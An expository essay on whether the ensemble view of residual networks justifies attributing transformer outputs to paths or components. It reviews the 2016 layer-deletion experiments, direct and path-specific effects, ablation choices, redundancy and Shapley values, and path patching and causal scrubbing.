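# Can a Transformer's Outputs Be Attributed to Paths Through Its Residual Stream? What the Ensemble View of Residual Networks Supports

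## Residual streams, paths and attribution: the basic terms

In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. This design was developed for image recognition, where it made networks of more than a thousand layers possible, and it is now a standard part of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Because each layer only adds something, we can redraw the network as many overlapping routes from input to output, some passing through most of the layers and others through very few. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) redrew image networks this way in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They found that deleting a single layer from a trained network hardly hurt its performance, and argued that these networks behave like ensembles, which are groups of separate networks whose predictions are averaged. Does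 that finding justify saying how much each route or part of a transformer contributed to a particular output?

Much research depends on the answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, explains behaviour largely by identifying the parts and connections responsible for it, which researchers call a circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that some methods for editing models and making them safer assume that such modules exist. But in their tests, removing the circuit for one task hurt that task barely more than removing another task's circuit did (by 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits, and 5.4 with another). Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, cite the ensemble finding when they introduce paths as units of explanation,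 and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) even describes "relatively independent computational paths". The finding also complicates attribution, because if a network works nearly as well without a layer, it is hard to say what that layer was responsible for. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this problem in a language model where later layers partly made up for a missing one. They asked whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the parts that compensate once it is gone.

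### From the residual block to the logits

The basic unit is the residual block:

y = x + f(x)

A residual block computes y = x + f(x), where x is the vector (a list of numbers) that enters the block, f is the computation the block has learned, and y is what the next block receives. The x added to f(x) is the skip connection. An ordinary layer computes y = f(x), so any information in x that f doesn't pass on is lost. A residual block preserves x unless f cancels it, and when f(x) is zero the block outputs x unchanged.

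*mHC* (2025) notes that f has changed greatly over the past decade, from convolutions to attention, while the addition has kept its original form. That form may not last, as *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model with four parallel streams instead of one. Each block mixes the four streams in proportions that depend on the token. The formulas below are for the standard design and would need amending for such a model.

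A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding. Each layer then adds to the vector at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output back.

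Each transformer layer consists of two residual blocks in a row:

- The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones (the attention pattern), uses them to mix vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.
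- The MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small conventional network that works on each position separately.

Programmers usually write the attention block as one large matrix operation over all the heads. Elhage and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as each head adding its own output to the residual stream, so we can treat each head as a separate component.

Before a block reads the stream, a normalization step brings the vector to a standard size. In RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common versions, the step divides the vector by

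σ(z) = √((z₁² + … + z_d²) / d)

and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The other version, layer normalization, also subtracts the average entry first. Normalization changes only the copy that the block reads. The stream itself runs on unscaled to the end, where one last normalization precedes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities.

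Take a model with two transformer layers, so four residual blocks. Write e for the embedding, a₁ and a₂ for the outputs of the attention blocks, and m₁ and m₂ for those of the MLP blocks, all at the final token position. The final residual stream is

z = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

This is the component sum, and it is exact for any number of layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) count anything that adds its output to the stream as a component, including an attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. For convenience, they also count the embedding. The sum can be divided as finely as one likes, as long as nothing is counted twice.

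What the sum leaves out is where each term came from. Apart from normalization, and from what attention brings in from earlier positions, the terms are

a₁ = Attn₁(e)
m₁ = MLP₁(e + a₁)
a₂ = Attn₂(e + a₁ + m₁)
m₂ = MLP₂(e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂)

So m₂ is the last block's output given everything before it. For that reason, the component sum doesn't show what m₂ would have been if a₁ had been different, and it is not yet a sum over paths.

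### Counting paths

A path either goes through or skips each block in the network. Each block doubles the number of possible paths, so a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ. Veit and colleagues label each path with a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every block it enters. Their main network has 54 blocks and therefore about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. The language model in McGrath and colleagues' experiments has 32 layers, or 64 blocks, which give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ paths, compared with 65 terms in its component sum. Even this count treats all the heads in an attention block as one unit and ignores the choice of which earlier position to read from.

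Some paths are easy to interpret, such as the shortest one, which skips every block and runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding. Since this path moves no information between positions, it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama", which often follows "Barack".

To study paths one by one, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each its own copy of the input. For a network with two residual blocks, f₀ and then f₁, the output becomes

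f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The four x's are copies of the same input. The copy x₀ skips both blocks, x₁ goes through f₀ only, x₂ through f₁ only, and x₃ through both. When all four are equal, the formula gives the output of the original network. Changing one copy changes the input to its path without changing the inputs to the others. This is the unraveled or "treeified" view. It has four inputs but only three terms, because f₁ receives the sum of x₂ and f₀(x₃).

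### What it means to attribute an output

People attribute a language model's output to words in the prompt, examples in the training data, or parts of the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "mechanistic" for analysis that deals with the model's internals and backs its causal claims with interventions. Attribution to components and paths is mechanistic in this sense.

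The output being attributed is usually the logit of one token, or the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains an advantage of the logit difference, which is that it equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. A single logit can rise by the same amount as all the others without changing any probability, so McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, subtract the average logit first.

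Suppose a model answers correctly and an attention head seems to have helped. We can ask what the head itself wrote to the residual stream in favour of the answer, what would change without the head, or how much of its influence travelled along a particular path. These questions can have quite different answers for the same head.

**Direct effect.** Hold the final normalization factor σ at the value it took on the original input. The logit of a token t is then

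(e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂) · w_t / σ

where w_t is the direction in the stream that the unembedding assigns to t (with the learned constants of the normalization folded in). The expression splits into five numbers, one per component, and each number is that component's direct effect. Reading them off is known as direct logit attribution, and it takes a single run of the model. McGrath and colleagues show that the number also has a causal meaning: it is how much the logit would fall if one set the component's output to zero while holding everything else fixed. Only components at the final token position can have a direct effect. Whatever a component computes at an earlier position has to pass through some attention head first.

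The **total effect** of a component is the change in the logit when we alter the component and recompute everything after it. It includes the direct effect and any effect through later blocks, which receive a changed stream.

A **path-specific effect** is the change in the output when an alteration reaches it only along chosen routes, while every other route carries what it carried before. The definition comes from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a paper on causal inference rather than neural networks. One of its examples is a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis. The total effect therefore combines a harmful route with a protective one, and their balance depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant.

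Rushing and Nanda illustrate the gap between direct and total effect with a head whose direct effect on the logit is 0.5 but whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2. A toy model reproduces these figures. Its residual stream is a single number whose final value is the logit. The embedding contributes 1.0 and the head adds 0.5. A later MLP layer reads the running total s and adds 0.6 × (2 − s), so it adds more when the total is low.

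| Where the head's output is missing | MLP layer reads | MLP layer adds | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | |
| In the final sum only | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| In the MLP layer's input only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | +0.3 |
| In both | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

The second row gives the direct effect and the last row the total effect. The third row isolates the path from the head through the MLP layer, along which the head lowered the logit. Rushing and Nanda use the term "self-repair" for the 0.3 that comes back after the head is removed.

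In the toy model, the changes along the two routes add up to the total change. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up this way in linear models but not in general. A transformer is nonlinear, but its last step is an addition, so with σ held fixed, the direct effect and the combined effect through all later blocks sum to the total effect. The combined effect is harder to divide among individual routes, because several of them may meet inside the same nonlinear block.

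Which effects count as "direct" also depends on which components the experimenter freezes, or holds at their original values. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), an analysis of the small language model GPT-2, uses path patching to measure the influence of one head on a chosen receiver, which can be a later head or the final stream. The experimenter replaces that head's output with its output from a different prompt, freezes the other heads, and records what the receiver would now compute. The experimenter then puts that value into a last run on the original prompt. MLP layers and normalization stay unfrozen throughout, so a "direct effect on the logits" in that study includes routes through MLP layers, which the strict definition leaves out.

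### What goes in place of a removed component

Ablating, or removing, a component means replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another input, often one drawn at random. Another method uses the component's output from a run in which random noise has corrupted the prompt. A head may never output zeros in normal use, so zero ablation can give later blocks a stream unlike any they received in training. Resampling keeps the values realistic, but the result varies with the input drawn, so McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts.

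The choice of replacement can determine whether a head appears to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. When they replaced one head's output with its output on a noise-corrupted prompt, the figure fell to 82.5%. When the replacement came from the same sentence with a different number, the figure was 88.0%. They guess that the head helps register that the token before the hyphen is a number, whichever number it is. Swapping one number for another preserves that information, which would explain why the second replacement had almost no effect.

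## The 2016 experiments that deleted layers from image networks

Veit and colleagues zero-ablated an entire residual block in trained image classifiers, replacing y = x + f(x) with y = x so that only the skip connection remained. They then measured how many more images the network misclassified, without retraining it.

### The unraveled view

To explain why deletion did so little harm, Veit and colleagues rewrote the network as a set of paths. Take three blocks, f₁, f₂ and f₃, with input y₀. The final output is

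y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Substituting for y₂ gives

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

and substituting for y₁ gives

y₃ = [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The input y₀ now appears eight times, once for each of the 2³ paths. It appears only once in f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))), the output of a network without skip connections.

On this picture, deleting a residual block removes the half of the paths that go through it and leaves the other half intact. Deleting a layer from an ordinary network breaks the only path there is. (One can also unravel an ordinary network, neuron by neuron, but then all the paths have the same length.)

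Although there are eight paths, the last line adds only four terms: the input and the outputs of the three blocks. A referee made this point in the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2016) published alongside the paper. Whether the four terms split further depends on whether the blocks are linear.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The residual network had 110 layers in 54 blocks. For comparison, Veit and colleagues trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, and gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any one. They also tested a 200-layer residual network with 66 blocks on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

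Deleting any one layer reduced the VGG network's accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from the 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that downsample. These blocks shrink the image grid and change the size of the representation, and deleting one reduced accuracy modestly. The ImageNet network behaved similarly, with somewhat larger losses at the downsampling blocks.

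Veit and colleagues then deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rose smoothly with the number deleted, which they took as the main sign of an ensemble, since an ensemble also gets gradually worse as it loses members. With ten blocks deleted, 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths remain, about one in a thousand, and the error was around 20%. That is roughly triple the intact network's error of about 6%, though they call the drop in performance up to this point slight, and it is slight compared with the 90% error of guessing. With 20 blocks deleted, performance dropped severely.

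In another experiment they swapped random pairs of blocks, leaving out the downsampling blocks and any pair whose dimensions didn't match. Swapping creates paths that never existed in training, some of which apply late transformations before early ones. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling. This fits the ensemble comparison less well than the deletions do, because the order of an ensemble's members doesn't affect the average of their predictions.

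An early version of the paper was titled *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. One NeurIPS referee objected that it never defined "ensemble" and thought the experiments supported only the weaker claim that the networks behave like ensembles. The published title makes that weaker claim, and the paper describes residual networks as "not strict ensembles". Members of an ordinary ensemble are trained separately, whereas the paths in a residual network share weights, as Dherin and Munn (2025) also note in *On residual network depth*.

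Veit and colleagues used ordinary training in their deletion experiments, not stochastic depth, a method from the same year that might well make a network resilient to deletion. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes the method, which skips a random set of blocks for each small batch of training images. The chance of keeping a block fell from nearly 1 at the start of the network to 0.5 at the end, so a 54-block network trained with about 40 blocks at a time. At test time all the blocks ran, each scaled by how often it had been kept during training. The method reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 6.41% to 5.25%, and Huang and colleagues suggested that it implicitly trains an ensemble of 2ⁿ networks with shared weights. When Veit and colleagues repeated the single deletions on a network trained this way, it was only slightly more resilient, mostly at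 the downsampling blocks, so ordinary training is enough to produce most of the effect.

### Which paths carry the gradient

The other half of the paper is about training. Training changes each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and the gradient has to travel back from the output to reach the early blocks. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) sets out the algebra. Going back through a residual block multiplies the gradient by I + J, where the identity matrix I stands for the skip connection and J is the matrix of derivatives of f. For n blocks the product is

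(I + J₁)(I + J₂) … (I + Jₙ)

Multiplying out the brackets gives 2ⁿ terms, one for each way of choosing I or J from each bracket. The gradient is therefore an exact sum over paths, with every J computed at the values from the full network's forward pass.

The number of paths that go through exactly x of the 54 blocks is the binomial coefficient C(54, x), so more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. To measure how much gradient paths of each length carry, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient back along one path at a time. For a path of length k, they chose k blocks at random, sent the gradient through f in those blocks, and used the skip connection in the others. They took 1,000 measurements at each length and found that the gradient shrank roughly exponentially as paths got longer.

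They then multiplied the number of paths of each length by their average gradient. Almost all of the gradient came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues call these the effective paths. A short calculation gives the same range. If each block on a path cuts the gradient to a quarter, the contribution of paths of length x is proportional to C(54, x) × (1/4)ˣ, which peaks at 10 and 11 blocks and has about 97% of its total between 5 and 17.

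The multiplication ignores the direction of the gradients. Gradients along different paths can partly cancel, so the product is an upper limit on the total gradient from all paths of one length. The product also describes a network at the end of training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) argues that the ensemble changes during training, and Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, interpret that result to mean that the ensemble gets deeper.

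Veit and colleagues checked their conclusion by training a network from scratch with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch. Path lengths in a 23-block network centre on 11.5, and about 99% of the paths fall in the effective range. This network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for one trained with all blocks active, and the difference was not statistically significant. Long paths are evidently unnecessary for training a good classifier on CIFAR-10.

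They also used path lengths to explain the deletion results. A path survives only if it went through none of the deleted blocks. Deleting d blocks from n therefore leaves a share C(n − d, x) / C(n, x) of the paths of length x. For one deletion from 54 blocks, this simplifies to (54 − x)/54, so short paths mostly survive and the single path through all 54 blocks never does. The formula gives these shares:

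| Path length | After 1 deletion | After 10 deletions | After 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blocks | 91% | 34% | 9% |
| 11 blocks | 80% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 17 blocks | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 blocks | 50% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |

Veit and colleagues point out that many effective paths remain after ten deletions. About 1.5 trillion do, but the full network had about 82 trillion, so it lost 98% of its effective paths and still classified about 80% of the images correctly. Either the paths are extremely redundant or the number of intact paths doesn't determine accuracy.

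### Average accuracy and individual outputs

These experiments measured average accuracy and training gradients. None of them measured how much a path contributed to a given output.

Accuracy changes only when the highest-scoring class changes for some image. Deleting a block may remove much of the score for "dog", but the image still counts as correct if "dog" scores higher than the other nine classes. Averaging over the whole test set can also hide the importance of a block that matters a lot for only a few kinds of image.

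Two of the three original researchers later built a network in which this kind of specialisation is visible. In *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* (2017), Veit and Belongie gave each block a small gate that controls whether the block runs for a given image. A penalty in training kept the gates from running every block. Some blocks came to specialise in animals or man-made objects, and the 101-layer version was more accurate than the standard network on ImageNet with 33% less computation. They had trained the network to divide its work in this way, so the result doesn't show that ordinary residual networks do the same.

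Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) present some evidence in *Do ResNets Route?* that ResNets do route, to a degree. They ran two standard ImageNet classifiers with every possible combination of blocks switched off. The combinations that most affected the predicted class were more alike for two images of the same class than for images of different classes, although all images shared a large core. Yan and colleagues call the path view "structural rather than functional" because it lists the routes through a network without showing what each does for a particular prediction.

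The gradient measurements can't establish how much of the output a path supplied, because a gradient describes only how the output would respond to a small change. If a block adds the same vector to every input, its derivatives are all zero and no path through it carries any gradient, but that vector could still determine which class the network predicts.

### Successive refinement as a rival explanation

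The ensemble account doesn't explain why later blocks still work after a deletion, even though their inputs are unlike those they had in training. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) raised this question in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* and proposed a different explanation. A residual image network consists of a few stages, separated by downsampling. On their account, the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks improve that estimate without changing what the features represent. Deleting a block then gives the next one a slightly worse version of its usual input. Reordering does limited harm because the blocks in a stage all do similar work on the same features. This would also explain why deleting a downsampling block does more harm, since the network changes from one set of features to another there.

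Greff and colleagues tested whether the blocks in a stage estimate the same features, using a 50-layer network and 5,000 ImageNet images. If they do, the difference between a block's estimate and the value the stage settles on should average zero. The average was close to zero in the first three stages, but the fourth stage underestimated. The spread of the differences also shrank from block to block, which they took as a sign of refinement. The shrinking spread is weak evidence if the settled value is taken from the end of the stage, because even a series of random steps gets closer to its own endpoint.

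Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, made the idea more precise. Let h be the vector entering a block, F(h) the block's output and L the loss, the error measure that training reduces. When F(h) is small,

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

Training lowers L, so it favours blocks whose output points against the gradient ∂L/∂h. Each block then moves h slightly towards a better answer. In all four network designs tested on CIFAR-10, the outputs pointed against the gradient on average, most clearly in the later blocks.

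If the blocks voted independently, one could attribute part of the network's output to one block without considering the others. But a block that refines an estimate responds to the errors left by earlier blocks, so its output depends on theirs.

Both accounts predict that deleting or swapping layers will do only mild damage, so the 2016 experiments can't show which is right. A NeurIPS referee suggested a simpler explanation than either, that each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs. The referee added that the experiments didn't rule out the possibility that the members of an ensemble might all vote the same way.

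The harm from deleting a block can depend on the block's position. Counting paths doesn't explain this, because every block lies on exactly half of the paths, and on the same share of the paths of any given length. The refinement account does, because later blocks have little to refine without a first estimate. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that deleting the first block was catastrophic in two of their four designs, while deleting most later blocks had little effect. In those two designs, the first block changed the representation drastically, with an output up to twice the size of its input. The other two designs, a 110-layer network like Veit and colleagues' and a wider, shallower one, had no block whose deletion was as harmful. Both contain extra convolution layers between the stages, which apparently do the work that the first blocks do in the other designs. Skip connections alone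 therefore don't guarantee the resilience that Veit and colleagues found, which also depends on the rest of the design.

Running a block more times than it ran in training is another way to separate the accounts. A block that refines the answer might keep improving it, but the ensemble account gives no reason to expect this. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of the 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the values from exploding. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53% on borderline test images, where a small change in probability would flip the answer. This favours refinement only weakly, because the gain was roughly five images out of about 51 and the average loss on the test set got worse.

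If later blocks all performed the same refinement, they should also work with one shared set of weights. Sharing the weights with no other change gave worse results than an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters. When each use of the shared block had its own normalization settings, the error fell to 6.62%, which was better than the 38-layer network's 6.99% but worse than the 6.13% that the 110-layer network reached with separate weights. The blocks therefore seem to perform related but not identical refinements.

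The best evidence against a long chain of refinements comes from *Multi-Residual Networks* (Abdi and Nahavandi, 2016), which puts several functions side by side in each block and adds up their outputs. Functions in the same block all read the same input, so they can't correct one another. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block reached an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, against 6.61% for the original 110-layer network with the same number of parameters (a later version of the 110-layer network reached 6.37%). Abdi and Nahavandi concluded that deep residual networks behave like ensembles. Their result shows that this task doesn't need dozens of successive steps, although equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two networks work in the same way.

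Their results are also evidence against explaining accuracy by the number of paths. They trained an 8-layer network with 23 functions per block and the same number of parameters as the other two. By their count, it has 2⁶⁹ paths, compared with 2⁶⁰ for the 14-layer network and 2⁵⁴ for the 110-layer one, but it had the highest error of the three, 7.37%.

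## Three views on what the finding licenses

Researchers could draw three different lessons from the resilience of residual networks. One is that a network's paths are separate enough to score one at a time. Another is that a resilient network has several ways to reach the same answer, so there may be no single correct way to divide the credit among them. The third is that attribution rests on arithmetic and experiments, so it doesn't depend on resilience. Nobody has published any of these as a complete argument, so the versions below are reconstructions from published premises.

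### The separate-paths view

1. The output of a residual network is a combination of the outputs of its paths.
2. The paths depend only weakly on one another.
3. Short paths do most of the work.
4. If the parts of a whole depend only weakly on one another, we can measure what each part contributes without considering the rest.
5. So we can score each path separately, and the scores of the short paths will account for most of the output.

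In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) supply the first three premises for networks built from attention layers. They rewrite such a network as "a linear combination of weakly-interdependent paths", each passing through at most one head per layer. With skip connections, they write, these networks behave "like an ensemble of weakly-dependent shallow networks". They also prove that stacked attention without skip connections or MLP layers quickly makes all token positions alike, which is a reason to expect long paths to contribute little. After testing paths of different lengths in small trained transformers, they concluded that "the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths".

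In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) come closest to taking the step from there to attribution. They set out to separate the contributions of different paths to a model's predictions. If every block were linear, the output would be an exact sum with one term per path, and they suggest that the size of a path's matrix could then measure its importance. For real networks, they approximate the blocks with jets, which generalise Taylor series and leave a remainder. *The Residual Expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar framework for transformers and asks readers whether it is "obviously flawed in some way".

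If the argument worked, it would make attribution much easier. Only 2,081 of the paths in a 64-block model enter two blocks or fewer. If those paths carried nearly all of the output, a researcher could inspect all of them and ignore the rest.

The second premise is the weak point, because "depend" has a different meaning in each source. Veit and colleagues concluded that paths "do not strongly depend on each other" because accuracy survived the deletion of blocks. Dong and colleagues based their claim on the form of an equation, in which each path multiplies the input by its own weights and the paths interact only through the attention patterns. The fourth premise requires independence in a third sense, that removing one path leaves the contributions of the others unchanged.

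Neither result establishes this. The 2016 experiments deleted whole blocks and never removed one path alone. Dong and colleagues call the members of their ensemble "inter-dependent", since each attention head lies on many paths of different lengths, and altering one head alters all of them.

The third premise is also weaker than it looks. Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient short paths carry, and Dong and colleagues measured how well short paths perform a task by themselves. A path that performs badly by itself could still determine which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher when its output is added to the others.

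### The redundancy view

1. Deleting a component from a residual network often barely changes the output.
2. The reason is that other components can supply what the deleted one supplied.
3. When several components can each supply the same thing, reasonable methods of dividing the credit give different answers.
4. Nothing about the network itself makes one of these methods the right one.
5. So resilience is a reason to doubt that each component has a single correct share of the credit.

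Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so if a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Ablating one component at a time applies the same test to a network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) therefore warns that an ablation with no effect doesn't show that the component had no role.

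The usual measures can diverge widely. Suppose that components A and B each raise the logit of the right answer from 0 to 1 when active alone, and that the logit is still 1 when both are active. Removing either one from the pair leaves the logit at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Here A and B are each sufficient and neither is necessary. Ablating one at a time tests for necessity and gives each a score of 0. Removing both and then restoring one tests for sufficiency and gives each a score of 1. The two scores therefore add up to 0 under ablation and 2 under restoration, although the logit rose by 1.

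Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoid this mismatch. We remove the components one at a time, record how much the logit falls with each removal, and average these falls for each component over all possible orders. If we remove A first, the logit doesn't change until we remove B, when it falls by 1. If we start with B, the fall comes when we remove A. Each component therefore averages ½, and the two averages add up to the total fall of 1.

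Direct effects depend on how the network is wired, and at least three kinds of wiring fit the description:

- **Backup:** A writes 1 in the direction of the right answer. B comes later and writes 1 only if A's contribution is missing.
- **Erasure:** A and B both write 1, and a later MLP layer subtracts anything above 1.
- **Relay:** A and B each write a signal that the unembedding ignores. A later MLP layer writes 1 if it finds at least one of the signals.

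| Wiring | Direct effect of A | Direct effect of B | Direct effect of the MLP layer | Fall after removing A or B alone | Fall after removing both | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 | 0 | (no such layer) | 0 | 1 | ½ each |
| Erasure | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | ½ each |
| Relay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ each |

The direct effects add up to 1 in every row, as the component sum requires, but they are distributed differently across the components. Ablation and Shapley values are the same for all three networks, because both depend only on the logits that remain after removals.

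None of the measures suits every purpose. In the backup network, the Shapley value gives half the credit to B, which wrote nothing. That makes sense if we want to know how much the answer relies on having B available, but not if we want to know what produced the answer on this occasion. In the relay network, the direct effect gives A and B no credit, although the MLP layer would have written nothing without a signal from one of them.

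Shapley values also depend on how we divide the network into components. If we count the relay's MLP layer as a third component, it receives ⅔ and A and B receive ⅙ each. If B consisted of two heads, each sufficient by itself, treating them separately would reduce A's share from ½ to ⅓ without any change to the network. Direct effects don't have this problem, since an attention layer's direct effect is the sum of its heads' direct effects.

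An exact calculation is also impractical. For 64 blocks it would require up to 2⁶⁴ runs, one for each combination of blocks, so one would have to sample some of the orders. Chen and colleagues mention Shapley values only as a future addition to their method.

Real networks are known to have backups. Mueller classes them as preemption, where one cause acts first and stops another from acting, as when Suzy's rock arrives before Billy's. He writes that ablating one component at a time would find the first cause and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup is partial. A complete backup keeps the output unchanged, as in the table, so ablation would miss both components. McGrath and colleagues found partial backups in a language model. They suggest that theories of actual causality, which define what caused an outcome in a particular case, may help decide which component was responsible.

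Measuring effects on a continuous scale doesn't remove the difficulty. Mueller points out that researchers who build circuits usually drop every component whose effect is below a threshold. If two redundant components each have a small effect when ablated alone, both may be dropped. He recommends also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, and keeping those that then produce the behaviour. In the example above, this would identify both A and B, but it wouldn't determine how much credit each should get.

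The argument's second premise needs more support than the 2016 finding provides. The NeurIPS referee's simpler explanation applies here too. If the deleted component's output was small, there is hardly any credit to dispute. Mueller grants that when several components push towards the same output, their effects often add up, so ablation can detect each one. He also noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

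Removing components in pairs can distinguish these cases. If the effects of two components add up, removing both lowers the logit by the sum of the drops from removing each alone. In the example, removing either component alone leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1.

Redundancy can also depend on which prompts a researcher chooses. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which make country names more likely. The two may look interchangeable on a narrow set of prompts, but a more varied set would show that they respond to different terms.

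The fourth premise is more philosophical. One could reply that each measure is correct for a different question, and that the word "credit" is ambiguous. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know which components to remove together, while someone explaining one answer needs to know what each component wrote.

### The intervention view

1. The final residual stream is exactly the sum of its components' outputs, whether or not the network tolerates deletion.
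2. With the normalization factor fixed, this sum gives the direct effect of every component.
3. Any further claim about what a component or path did is a claim about what would change under a specified intervention, and we can test it by carrying out the intervention.
4. So attribution doesn't need the ensemble finding.
5. Networks that tolerate deletion equally well can have different direct effects and different effects along their paths.
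6. So the ensemble finding isn't enough for attribution either.

The fifth premise follows from the three small networks above. Removing A, B or both has the same effect in all three, but the networks differ in what A writes and where its influence goes. In the backup network, hiding A's output from B alone would raise the logit to 2, because B would add its own 1 to A's 1.

The first two premises draw on Elhage and colleagues, who also use the word "ensemble". They describe a transformer with a single attention layer as "an ensemble of a bigram model and several 'skip-trigram' models". A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one, while a skip-trigram model also uses one earlier token. They say that the terms for different paths "can be reasoned about independently, and additively combine to create model behavior", and they credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same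 structure. This sounds like the separate-paths view, but their sum comes from multiplying out the layers of a simplified transformer with no MLP layers or normalization, and doesn't rely on the network surviving deletions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues come even closer to the separate-paths view when they introduce path patching. They write that residual networks "naturally decompose into a sum of paths" and that a few shallow paths often contribute most of the effect, citing Veit and colleagues. But path patching doesn't depend on either claim. A researcher hypothesises which paths matter for a behaviour, feeds a different input to all the other paths, and measures how far the output moves. The result is meaningful even if the paths interact strongly.

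*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the research organisation Redwood Research, introduces a more general test. It treats a hypothesis about a network as a list of permitted swaps. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head only detects whether the previous token is a number. The head's outputs should then be interchangeable across all prompts where the previous token is a number. The test makes all the permitted swaps at once and checks whether the model performs as well as before. It doesn't assume that paths are independent or that their effects add up.

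This approach belongs to a broader theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) offer in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Under the theory's criterion, as Barez and colleagues summarise it, a simplified description of a network is correct if intervening on the description has the same effects as the corresponding intervention on the network.

Redundancy makes passing such a test weaker evidence than it may seem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that a network decides by majority vote among identical voters. Any set of paths that contains a majority passes their test perfectly, whatever the remaining voters do. With five voters, ten different sets of three would pass, and each would look like a complete explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient,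 not whether it is complete.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about activation patching, which replaces outputs as resample ablation does. A successful patch shows that changing the component can change the behaviour, but other pathways may change it equally well. To claim that the component was necessary, a researcher also has to specify what else stays fixed.

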